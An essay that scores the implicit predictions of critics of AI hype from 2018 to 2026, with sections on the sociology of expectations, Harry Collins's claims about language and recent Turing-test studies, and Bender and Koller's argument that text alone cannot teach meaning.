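# How well the critics of AI hype have predicted AI, 2018 to 2026

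## What hype critics claim and how their claims can be scored

Hype critics argue that the claims people make for a technology go beyond the evidence and serve those who make them. Since 2018, critics of AI hype have mainly targeted deep learning and large language models (LLMs). Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. LLMs are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Many of the critics work in science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how people make, promote and use scientific knowledge and technologies. Others are linguists, roboticists, computer scientists or journalists.

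Few of these critics set out to forecast anything, but a claim that driverless cars are mostly salesmanship, or that office chatbots are a fad, implies a prediction that readers can check after a few years. Enough time has now passed to check seven such arguments. They concern whether a machine can master language without living in a society, whether text alone can teach meaning, how far deep learning can go, when cars will drive themselves, whether medical and predictive systems work outside the laboratory, what generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) does for people at work, and whether a market crash or an "AI winter" (a period in which funders lose faith in the field) is coming.

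### What a promise does

The reasons for studying hype come mostly from the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies (STS) that Harro van Lente, Mads Borup, Nik Brown and others developed from the early 1990s. Van Lente argued in a 1993 study that people who promise a technology are acting on the world as well as describing it. Brown and Michael (2003) repeat his formula in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Brown (2003) wrote in *Hope Against Hype* that talking up biotechnology brought in money from funding agencies and investors and won over patients, the public and regulators.

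Both works draw on the case of xenotransplantation, or transplanting animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s one of the main British companies in the field expected to run clinical trials in 1996. The drug company Novartis funded the British firm Imutran, and kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the research. Expectations also influenced regulation. A government regulator told Brown and Michael that the supervising committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because its founders were thinking of whole organs and not of cells for the brain. British law then allowed some very severe experiments on primates, which promoters justified by the size of the expected benefit. After the animal results disappointed, Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran almost overnight. Van Lente had already described how such collapses happen. As doubts grow, advocates have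 to promise more to keep their backers, until they can no longer do so.

This theory covers how promises come to be fulfilled as well as why they fail. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial, set out the field's programme. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies that work to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person at all tasks). It sums up the argument as saying that a promise brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it likelier that somebody will fulfil it. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) distinguishes two patterns. In a promise-requirement cycle, a vague picture of a possible world becomes a list of functions that somebody has to deliver, the list attracts funding and a protected project, and after several rounds the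 gap between promise and technology may narrow. In a hype-disappointment cycle, expectations grow until they suddenly lose their power to coordinate people, and sometimes they grow again later in another form.

Nothing in the theory tells an observer in advance which of these cycles a technology is in. Yet hype critics often treat evidence that people are exaggerating as enough to show that a technology will disappoint. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack support from sound experiments or from mathematical theory. By that definition, a claim can be hype in the year someone makes it and true three years later. Evidence that people have a motive to exaggerate also doesn't show whether their systems will work. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed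 25 AI specialists in Britain, and many admitted that they often have to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds.

The literature offers a rough base rate. Brown wrote that early hopes "more often than not" fail to match later results, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes rising expectations that often end in disappointment, along with speculative investment and pressure to act before the opportunity vanishes. Expecting less than promoters promise is therefore a sensible default, but a weak one, and Brown and Michael found that people apply it with circular reasoning. One of their interviewees, a biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, was sure that stem cells would meet the same obstacles as xenotransplantation ("you can predict it"), while a kidney surgeon who had watched xenotransplantation fail thought stem cells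 would move quite quickly. The general pattern of optimism followed by obstruction could not settle their disagreement, because people who cite it treat high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, then treat its youth as a reason to distrust those hopes. A critic who concludes from loud hype alone that a fall is near is making the same circular argument, and still needs independent evidence about the technology.

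### Deflating claims and magnifying dangers

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology studies, criticized his fellow critics in an essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. The blogger Belshaw reprints its central passage in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel used "criti-hype" to describe critical writing "that is parasitic upon and even inflates hype". He argued that such writing keeps the boosters' picture of extraordinary change but replaces the benefits with risks. He criticized both journalists and academics. Since at least the 1990s, he wrote, university researchers had won grants to study the ethics of successive "emerging technologies", and many had repeated or enlarged the industry's claims in the process. Brown had seen something similar in biotechnology eighteen years earlier, where great hopes and great fears inflated each other.

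Vinsel names only the critics he objects to, but his complaint makes sense only in contrast to another kind of critic, one who doubts that the extraordinary change is coming. Someone who warns that AI will kill everyone, a warning to which Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's word, expects enormously powerful systems. A critic who deflates the industry's claims expects systems that stay limited, unreliable or little used. Stalled progress would therefore support the deflating critic over the alarmed one, while very capable systems would count against the deflating critic whether or not they harmed anyone.

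Hype critics differ from criti-hypers in whether they accept the claimed capability, not in whether they worry about harm. Much of Thais's worry is about systems that fail, such as tools that are supposed to detect criminality from a face, or medical models that break down in a new hospital. She doesn't accept that these systems work as claimed, and she fears what will happen if people believe they do.

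Vinsel made the point again in 2024, urging colleagues to start from the suffering of ordinary people and to stop studying technologies that barely exist. Neil Selwyn, who studies technology in education, applied this to schools in *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post that the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) republished. He admitted that he had been tempted by critiques of emotion-detecting AI in classrooms without checking how many schools used it, and wrote that hardly any did. Readers can check this example of deflation by counting the schools that use such AI.

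The seven arguments listed at the start concern only the deflating critics, including Vinsel himself, who in 2023 gave advice on how to think about generative AI. The alarmed critics have made forecasts too, but they based those forecasts on the enthusiasts' view of what AI can do. Counting these critics as hype critics would credit hype critique with its opponents' successful predictions.

### Whose record it is

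Critics of AI hype work in different fields, and it helps to group them before scoring their claims. The core critics are those who work in science and technology studies (STS) or the sociology of knowledge. Four of them appear in the cases: Harry Collins, a sociologist of science; Vinsel, whom Places Journal's profile *Lee Vinsel* lists as an associate professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech; Alex Hanna, a sociologist; and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy and has written on self-driving cars.

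An allied critic comes from another field and makes arguments that hype critics share or cite. Emily Bender is a computational linguist, Gary Marcus a cognitive scientist, and Rodney Brooks a roboticist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists. Luciano Floridi is a philosopher, Jeffrey Funk writes on the economics of new technologies, and Ed Zitron writes about the technology business for a general audience.

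In practice the groups mix. Thais, who works at a data science institute, cites Vinsel and Stilgoe alongside Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Bender and Hanna have written a book together. The distinction still matters, mainly because the groups have different grounds for doubt. Brown and Michael borrow the idea of a "certainty trough" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who produce technical knowledge tend to be unsure of it, because they have seen what can go wrong in the laboratory. People who use it are more confident. Doubt rises again among outsiders and competitors, who object on moral, economic or political grounds. Brooks, who has built robots for decades, is a doubtful insider, while Zitron is an outsider who doubts on financial grounds. Collins fits neither place neatly, since he is an outsider with a theory about what language requires. If Brooks's dates for self-driving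 cars prove accurate, that is evidence for the judgement of an experienced roboticist. It is evidence for STS only if an argument from STS would have led a reader to the same dates.

Another reason is that much of STS declined to forecast. Brown and Michael describe a shift from looking *into* the future to looking *at* it, that is, studying how people use talk of the future to gather resources and manage uncertainty. They say that the contributors to an earlier STS volume on the subject avoided prediction entirely. It would therefore be odd to credit the discipline with a roboticist's correct predictions or blame it for a cognitive scientist's wrong ones.

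### How to score a sentence

Critics mostly don't forecast, but their implicit predictions can be scored. An implicit prediction is what a reader who believed a critique would have had to expect, even though the critique gave no forecast. Van Lente's later article *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* points out that anticipation in science and technology happens in many informal ways as well as in official foresight exercises. Some critics reply that critique was never forecasting, a defence that deserves separate consideration. For scoring, it is enough that readers could have acted on the expectation, for example by declining to buy a product or fund a laboratory.

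The scorer first copies the critic's sentence word for word, with its date, because a paraphrase can change the claim. The scorer then writes down two readings: a strict one, which is the strongest prediction the wording supports, and a generous one, which is the weakest that is still a prediction. Each reading needs a measure and a date to judge it by. The scorer uses the critic's date if there is one. If the critic wrote "soon", the scorer has to choose a period that a reader at the time would have accepted, and state that choice. The scorer then gives one of four verdicts: borne out, failed, open (the date has not come), or not scorable (no outcome would count against it).

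Suppose a critic wrote in June 2023, "Nobody can trust a chatbot with a contract, and law firms will soon drop them." Let "soon" mean by the end of 2025, and suppose an annual survey follows the same law firms throughout.

| Reading | What it implies by the end of 2025 | What the invented survey finds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | Most firms that tried chatbots for contracts have stopped | 20% have stopped | Failed |
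| Generous | Most firms that kept them still make a lawyer check every clause | 85% of them do | Borne out |

The critic was wrong about adoption, which is how widely people use a system, and right about reliability, which is how consistently it performs. Neither result measures capability, which is what a system can do at its best; the chatbot's best contract may have been excellent. Critics and enthusiasts often answer a question about one of these with evidence about another, so anyone scoring their claims has to state which of the three each measure concerns.

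Small changes to the sentence would change the verdict. If the critic had written "by 2030" instead of "soon", the claim would be open. If the critic had written only that chatbots do not really understand contracts, the claim would be not scorable, unless the critic also named something that a system without understanding could never do. It would be too generous to read the original sentence as "chatbots will sometimes get a clause wrong", which came true but which no enthusiast in 2023 would have bet against.

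A few critics attach probabilities to their claims, which can be scored more exactly with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A critic who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

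Easy predictions can make a critic's average score misleadingly good. Suppose the same critic also gave 90% to nine things that almost everyone expected and that did happen. Each of those forecasts scores 0.01, so the average over all ten is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. That looks excellent, even though the critic was badly wrong on the only question that anyone disputed. Trivial predictions therefore have to be excluded, and a workable rule is to keep a prediction only if an informed opponent, asked at the time, would have given a clearly different probability. The same rule applies to verdicts without probabilities. If Brown is right about early hopes, a critic who says that every new gadget will deliver less than its makers promise will often be right, but that record is little evidence of how well the critic can judge the one technology that turns out to be the exception.

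### Where the scoring can go wrong

Hindsight is the worst of the dangers. Brown and Michael found a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened later. One senior researcher in xenotransplantation told them he had never really understood why people were so optimistic, while a surgeon admitted that he was being wise after the event. Anyone scoring the critics faces the same temptation, because a search of a prolific writer's output in late 2026 can turn up a sentence that now looks silly or one that looks prophetic. The best protection is to choose texts by how widely people read and cited them when they were new, and to score the main claim rather than the asides. Fixing the readings and measures before looking up the outcome would also help, although this is only partly possible for famous cases, where the scorer already knows what happened. Showing both readings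 at least lets others see where the scorer made a judgement.

The seven arguments are also a biased sample of hype critique, because all of them are prominent. The best-known critics are those who wrote the most quotable sentences, and quotable sentences tend to be bold. Belshaw remarks that algorithms promote the amazing and the terrible, and that a measured report he co-wrote for Friends of the Earth made no outlandish headlines. Galanos found a similar bias in the public debate on AI, where influential figures without technical expertise had spread utopian and dystopian pictures while few specialists took part. If the seven arguments do badly, less prominent critiques may still have done better, but nobody has counted them.

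Critics can also affect the outcomes they predict. By Brown and Michael's account, the Roslin researcher who said that stem cells would run into the old obstacles was helping to hold them back, because doubt from a respected insider makes allies harder to find. Selwyn doubts that criticism has this power over classroom technology and thinks many firms never meant to build the product at scale. Criticism seems unlikely to have had a large effect on AI since 2018, given how much money was invested despite it, but it could matter for a single product or a single hospital's purchase.

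A critic's accuracy should be compared with that of other predictors. Suppose a critic gets five out of ten disputed questions right, enthusiasts get three, and professional forecasters get seven. The critic would be a better guide than the enthusiasts but a worse one than the forecasters. A simple rule such as "next year will continue this year's trend" might have beaten all of them. The comparison has to use the same questions and the same dates, because critics and enthusiasts each prefer the questions on which they expect to be right.

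## Harry Collins on whether machines can master language without living in society

Of the four core critics, Harry Collins came closest to making a forecast. In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, he argued that deep learning could not master human language. Baum (2020) reviewed the book in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*. According to the review, Collins's central claim is that a machine that only observes people and processes data about them, without actively participating in human society, will "inevitably fall short" of human-level intelligence. By 2026 there were machines that had done little except process such data, and researchers had tested whether people could tell their conversation from a person's.

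### Knowledge that belongs to groups

Collins thinks brains mostly extract knowledge from the groups around them, and he complains that AI researchers treat it as something brains make. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) compares a person to a thermometer, because a person's fluency depends on the society around them just as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it. Much of what a group knows is also tacit, meaning that members pick it up from one another without anyone writing it down, and often no one could.

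One of his examples is an early gas laser, which he revisited with the computer scientist Simon Thorne in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). In their account, scientists who worked from the circuit diagram put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept one of the leads short, which turned out to matter, but they didn't need to know that to copy it. The explanation appeared in print only later, so a machine trained on everything published at the time would presumably have put the capacitor on the bench too.

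Collins thinks people can learn to talk like members of a group without doing the group's work. He spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and twice passed as one of them in tests where the judges could not see who was answering. Because immersion in the group's talk was enough, he treats language as the best test of whether a person or a machine has absorbed what a group knows. He asks whether a machine could take a person's place in a conversation without anyone noticing, which an experiment can answer. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked a different question, whether text alone can carry meaning.

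Collins's forerunner was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* came out in 1972. Dreyfus attacked programs that followed explicit rules, arguing that human skill doesn't work that way. A chess grandmaster, he argued, takes in the whole board at once, in a way nobody can fully explain. He concluded that no computer would ever beat one. Baum thinks Dreyfus was right about a lot, and counts his record as a reason to take outside critics seriously. Collins thinks Dreyfus put too much weight on having a body, since people with severe physical disabilities become fluent through conversation. On chess, Collins says Dreyfus "was not as wrong as it appears", because he argued from what people knew at the time, and nobody foresaw that searching a few moves further ahead would be enough to win. That standard is generous, since nearly everyone who makes a failed prediction argues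 from what people knew at the time.

Timms (2018) reports in *Computer says* that Collins also used the book to reject the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI would exceed human intelligence by 2045. Collins argued that nobody had designed deep learning to use language as flexibly as people do.

### The tests he proposed

Collins tested Google Translate with the cricket sentence "I field at short leg", which refers to a position close to the batter. He translated it into another language and back into English. It came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but French returned "I plant with short leg" and Chinese returned "I'm on short legs". Baum tried Chinese again for his review and got "I am in short leg field". He is American and didn't know what a short leg was, but he could see that the program had turned a verb into a noun. He thought the program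 had patterns from text but no model of grammar, let alone of cricket.

Baum's attempt is six years old and doesn't show how well current systems translate. The phrase has also become a poor test, because the book and its reviews discuss it, and a later system could have learned the right answer from them. A fair test would need a new phrase from a game or trade that people have hardly written about in the other language.

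Collins also cites Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader can only work out what a pronoun refers to by understanding the situation. In "The ladder did not fit in the van because it was too long", the word "it" means the ladder, and if "long" becomes "short", "it" means the van. Collins recalls a contest in New York based on such sentences, in which AI companies either declined to compete or did very badly. He used it as evidence against older, rule-based AI. For the systems of 2025 and 2026, the evidence is indirect. Conversation is full of pronouns like these, and a machine that often misread them would be recognizable as a machine in a long exchange, so a Turing test is relevant even though it doesn't score pronouns.

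Collins's main measure was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Programs had passed easy versions before 2018, but Collins didn't accept those as adequate. According to Baum, he wanted highly skilled judges who could ask about anything over an extended period.

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran the best-known recent test, with nearly 500 participants. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, or 15 in a replication, then decided which was the person, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The figure for Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was 56%, statistically no different from an even split, and for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, it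 was 23%.

The two newer models reached those scores only when the researchers told them what sort of character to play. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa-3.1 to 38%. Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that required. A follower of Collins could find some support for his view here, since the knowledge of how to pass came from people who live in society. In addition, the judges were students and paid online volunteers, not the skilled interrogators Collins had in mind.

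It isn't obvious who would count as skilled, though. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) summarises a related experiment with 284 people, in which judges who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them. On Collins's theory, the relevant skill is belonging to the group the machine is imitating. There is a hint of this in San Diego, where students did slightly better than the online volunteers, possibly because they could quiz each other about campus life.

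Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test much closer to what Collins had asked for. They ran it in Finnish and scored it with a measure from the imitation games that Collins and his colleague Robert Evans had developed, in which people from one social group try to pass as members of another. They registered in advance their prediction that the machine would fail. Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In earlier games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

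Thirty-six people completed the game in May 2026. They asked an unseen person and ChatGPT 5.2 questions of their own choosing, with no time limit, and games took from 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers gave the model the description of the experiment that the human players had received and let it write its own instructions, rather than writing a character for it. They added only a rule about the length of answers. This partly answers Bergen's point that models need people to tell them how to pass.

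The score is the number of correct judgements minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of judgements, including those where the judge was undecided. A perfect set of judges gets 1, and guessing gets about 0. At the end of their games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives (17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03. After single questions, the score was −0.02. Judges did worst when they relied on language, scoring −0.35, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a person. One would expect the opposite from Collins's theory, since everyday speech is the part of a language that people learn by living among its speakers.

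The result is imprecise because there were only 36 games. The spread of the final scores gives a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.36, and a score of 0.36 could mean that judges are right two times in three. The scores after single questions narrow the range to about −0.2 to 0.15. So Finns may be slightly able to detect the machine, but they don't recognize it as easily as they would if it made an outsider's blunders. Segersven and Henttonen also note that other Turing tests have produced different results.

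Machines seem to do worse with the language of smaller groups. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This seems to support Collins, although it may support Dreyfus more, since the model lacked bodily experience of climbing.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, studied the smallest possible group, one person and that person's friends. They built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had it impersonate that author in chats of up to ten minutes. The judges, who were friends and colleagues, chose the system over a human friend impersonating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment is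 weak evidence on whether friends can spot the copy. The paper cites a separate study in which machine-written replies fooled strangers far better than they fooled acquaintances.

Speech is harder for machines than writing. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,968 judgements of spoken dialogues between 28 people and nine speech systems, and none of the systems passed. Collins thinks most socialisation happens through spoken discourse, so he might cite this result as support. But tone and timing can reveal that a speaker is a machine, regardless of its social knowledge.

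### From language to morals

Collins had changed his argument before most of these results came in. In his 2024 article he grants that neural networks have brought "startling improvements in language handling", and says that learning from the internet "works brilliantly" for writing fluent English, because nearly everybody who writes there is fluent. He thus gives up most of his 2018 claim by accepting that a machine can become fluent from text without living in society.

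Collins now argues that a language model can't get a sense of truth from text. He divides human socialisation into stages. At home, a child learns to speak, and learns that a rattle is always a rattle because the parents call it that every time. Collins speculates that the idea of truth starts there, and that the rest of morality builds on it. School and specialist training come later. A language model skips the home stage and starts partway through school, trained on an internet where every opinion is available and nothing marks out the reliable ones. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had the wrong title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. Once a model has learned from text, developers train it to give acceptable answers, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation.

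An anonymous referee told Collins that the article was out of date before it appeared, because a newer ChatGPT had not invented any books. Collins answered that one example didn't matter much, and that if someone really had fixed the problem, he wanted to know how. He also said that critics should act as a "red team" for the AI industry, and that telling builders they will "never" manage something without taking some particular step is useful. If the critics are wrong, everyone learns something. This is a reasonable way to conduct research, but it also means that readers should take his "never" partly as a challenge, which readers in 2018 could not have known.

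By June 2026 Collins had published, with Thorne, Evans and Paul Newbury, a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models. Three concern a failure to reflect on what one knows, four concern how models deal with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) highlights the "response imperative", a tendency to produce an answer even when there is no basis for one. The four argue that people learn in the classroom when to admit that they don't know, and that models have never been in one. They trace all 13 failures to the way models get their information, and they invite readers to send in further kinds. The classification is useful to anybody who has to rely on these systems, but it doesn't predict that any of the failures will last.

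### Goats, cars and the end of the world

In his paper with Thorne, Collins addresses the harder question of why models keep improving if they lack what he says they lack. Their answer starts from the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks box A from three closed boxes, one holding a car and two holding goats. The host then opens C to show a goat and offers her the chance to switch to B. She should switch, because A still has its original 1/3 chance of holding the car, which leaves 2/3 for B.

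In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT the same puzzle but with glass doors. ChatGPT still advised switching, although the contestant could see what was behind them. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suppose that people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online, and that the model got the answer from that discussion or from developers who put it in "by hand". They don't think it had learned to reason better.

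To test this, they needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed, so in the last week of April 2025 they asked 20 models about a Monty Hall game played by survivors of an apocalypse. The contestant has chosen A, has been shown a goat in C, and must decide whether to switch. All 20 models recommended switching to B. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none noted that a goat might then be worth more than a car.

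Collins and Thorne put the same question to a human panel after explaining the original problem and its solution. They got 14 replies and set aside four, two that gave no reasons and two that got stuck disputing the original solution. All ten of the others did consider the value of the goat. Most saw that someone who wants a goat should stay with A, which holds one with a probability of 2/3. One chose box C, where the goat was already visible. Several had a weak grasp of the odds, and two thought they were even.

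The gap remains wide even if all four rejected replies count as misses, with people noticing the goat's value in 10 of 14 cases and the models in none of 20. But this is a single puzzle, and one human respondent pointed out that the usual logic holds if the contestant still wants the car. A question about the Monty Hall game more or less implies that she does. People who receive an odd puzzle from a researcher are also likely to look for a twist. The experiment shows that the models of spring 2025 shared a blind spot, but it can't show how many such blind spots there are or why they disappear.

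### What would count against the explanation

Collins and Thorne write that models will probably handle the apocalypse differently "in a year or two", once their paper is in circulation, because the answer will be in print. Whether or not this happens, the result won't count against their larger view that machines have no understanding of their own. If models start noticing the goat, that will fit their account. If models keep missing it, the short-term forecast will be wrong, but the larger view will look stronger.

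Collins and Thorne say that models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. Someone could test this by writing fifty puzzles with a twist of this sort, keeping them unpublished, and putting each one once to people and to current models. If the models did as well as the people, the claim would be false. The paper contains a very small trial of this kind, and the result counts against the claim. After ChatGPT had mastered the version with glass doors, Collins made up another with solid doors, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle", but the obvious explanation is that it had learned something more general than the answer to Fraser's question.

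Another test would be to train two models on the same writing, up to the same date, by different methods. If only one of them noticed the goat, a change in what people had written could not explain the difference. Collins and Thorne accept that better designs and training can improve models, and say they are describing only one class of improvements. Yet the central argument of the same paper is that models seem to be "getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer". The narrower claim is probably true of some improvements, but readers would need the broader one to know what to expect.

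The sweeping version is hard to test for two further reasons. Any surprising success might be something developers inserted by hand, and outsiders can't check because companies rarely publish their training data. Collins and Thorne also make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, fields such as molecular biology in which researchers agree so completely on methods that the work consists of solving set puzzles. If computers contribute new knowledge in some field, they write, that field "must be close to being hypernormal". Under this rule, no discovery by a machine could count against them, because the discovery itself would be evidence that the field was exempt.

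They acknowledge that AI keeps making startling breakthroughs, most of which had been "declared to be impossible by critics" like themselves. They also accept that future developments could prove their own arguments wrong, because they are "analysts not prophets". Yet in the same paper they predict that language-model technology "is not going to exceed human understanding".

### Verdicts

In the book, Collins said that deep learning was incapable of mastering language, and he set no date for this claim. One deep-learning system that masters language would be enough to refute him.

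| Reading | What it implies | Verdict in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | No deep-learning system can pass for a member of a society in a long written conversation unless it has taken part in that society | Failed |
| Generous | Such systems will still give themselves away where a group's knowledge lies mostly in its talk and practice | Borne out so far, on thin evidence |
| Claim with a date | AI will not exceed human intelligence by 2045 | Open |

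Collins's own theory weakens one objection he could make to the first verdict, that nobody has yet run his demanding test with highly skilled judges. He holds that fluency in the native language is an expertise that every member of a society has, so ordinary Finns are the skilled judges of who sounds like a Finn. They had as long as they wanted and could ask anything. Specialist judges matter for specialist groups, which the generous reading covers.

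Collins has a better reply, that language models do live in society in a sense. They learn from what billions of people have written, and human trainers correct them afterwards. Collins and Thorne make this argument when they call the success of deep learning a triumph of the sociology of knowledge, "among other things". They think neural networks succeeded because they come closer to socialisation than earlier programs did. But Collins was already writing about neural networks in 2018, and he said then that processing data about society was not enough. If reading now counts as a way of taking part in society, he and the engineers he was criticising no longer disagree about much.

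Read generously, Collins deserves modest credit, based on the climbers, the study of acquaintances and perhaps the goats. But an enthusiast in 2018 might well have agreed that machines would stay weak where there was little text to learn from.

Baum reviewed Collins's argument two years later. He thought Collins was probably right that deep learning would struggle with much of language, a judgment that has held up poorly, but he doubted that a machine would need to live among people. About a decade before the review, he had surveyed specialists in artificial general intelligence. Most of them thought a connection by text or voice would probably be enough, and on written conversation they were closer to the truth than Collins.

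In *How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models*, Agirdag argues that concepts from social theory could have helped people anticipate these systems, but that social theorists missed the chance because they rarely took part in designing them. One example he gives is Niklas Luhmann's theory of society, in which communication refers back to earlier communication. A reader of Luhmann might have been less surprised than Collins that a machine could learn to converse from records of other conversations. But Agirdag doesn't claim that any of these traditions supplied a blueprint, and he makes the connection after the fact, whereas Collins published his expectation in advance and in a form that could be proved wrong.

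## Emily Bender and colleagues on text without meaning

Collins expected machines to fail at language because they don't live among people. Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University gave a different reason in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They argued that a system can't learn what words mean just by reading, however much it reads, because text leaves too much out. Bender later co-wrote the paper that made "stochastic parrot" a common name for language models, and then a popular book, *The AI Con*, with Alex Hanna.

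### From form to meaning in four steps

Bender and Koller's argument runs as follows.

1. The form of language is whatever anyone can observe of it, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth.
2. Meaning is a relation between a form and something outside language.
3. A language model, by their definition, learns only by predicting strings of characters or words, so its training data contains nothing but form.
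4. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation in step 2.

If all four steps hold, a language model can't learn meaning.

They write the meaning relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, meaning what the speaker wants to convey or achieve. For example, e could be "Open the window!" and i the wish that the listener open a particular window. They define understanding as working out i from e. The listener starts from the expression's standing meaning, which is the same every time it is used, and adds knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

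Steps 1 and 2 are definitions, and step 3 was true of the models of the time, so the argument depends almost entirely on step 4. Bender and Koller support that step with findings about children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Babies learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room, but not from television or radio. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but they don't show that no other kind of learner could learn from text alone, and a language model is trained on far more words than any child hears.

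### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller illustrate step 4 with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

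They think the octopus could manage small talk, which only has to be coherent. It has more difficulty when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. To answer, the octopus would have to reason about things it has met only as strings of letters, and it fails.

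With the story, Bender and Koller made a general prediction that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They also ran two tests. In December 2019 they told GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, that a bear was chasing them and they had only sticks. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" For the second test, they wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist begins to give advice, and took the first five completions. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, it was to strap the sticks to one's chest. A third contained only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt".

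To test arithmetic, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This claim is easier to check than most made by hype critics because it specifies both a task and a class of system.

### Later models on the same prompts

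OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much larger model, in 2020. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay written after the conference where Bender and Koller presented their paper, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of their prompts on it. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. The report is second-hand, and Branwen worked hard on his prompts. But GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, which makes it a fairer test of the claim than any chatbot of 2026. It may have memorised the sum, but the prediction still failed, because Bender and Koller had said that no pure language model could solve the problem, whatever its method.

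GPT-2's failure had also been weaker evidence than it looked. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text, which aren't always true. One of the wrong sums appeared in a scene between Elsa and Olaf, characters from a Disney film, and characters in stories sometimes get sums wrong. *To Dissect an Octopus* gives a similar example from BERT, an earlier Google model. When a researcher gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a ___" to complete, its top prediction was "robin". Perhaps BERT couldn't handle the word "not", or perhaps its training hadn't rewarded true statements.

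Language models could give correct answers before they could give them consistently. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes how a critic, Smith, asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. The first answer was that there was nothing to worry about. He asked three more times and got a question about whether he owned a television, then a no, then a yes. Like the question about the bear, this one concerns everyday safety, and a model that answers such questions correctly half the time is little use to anyone who needs the answer.

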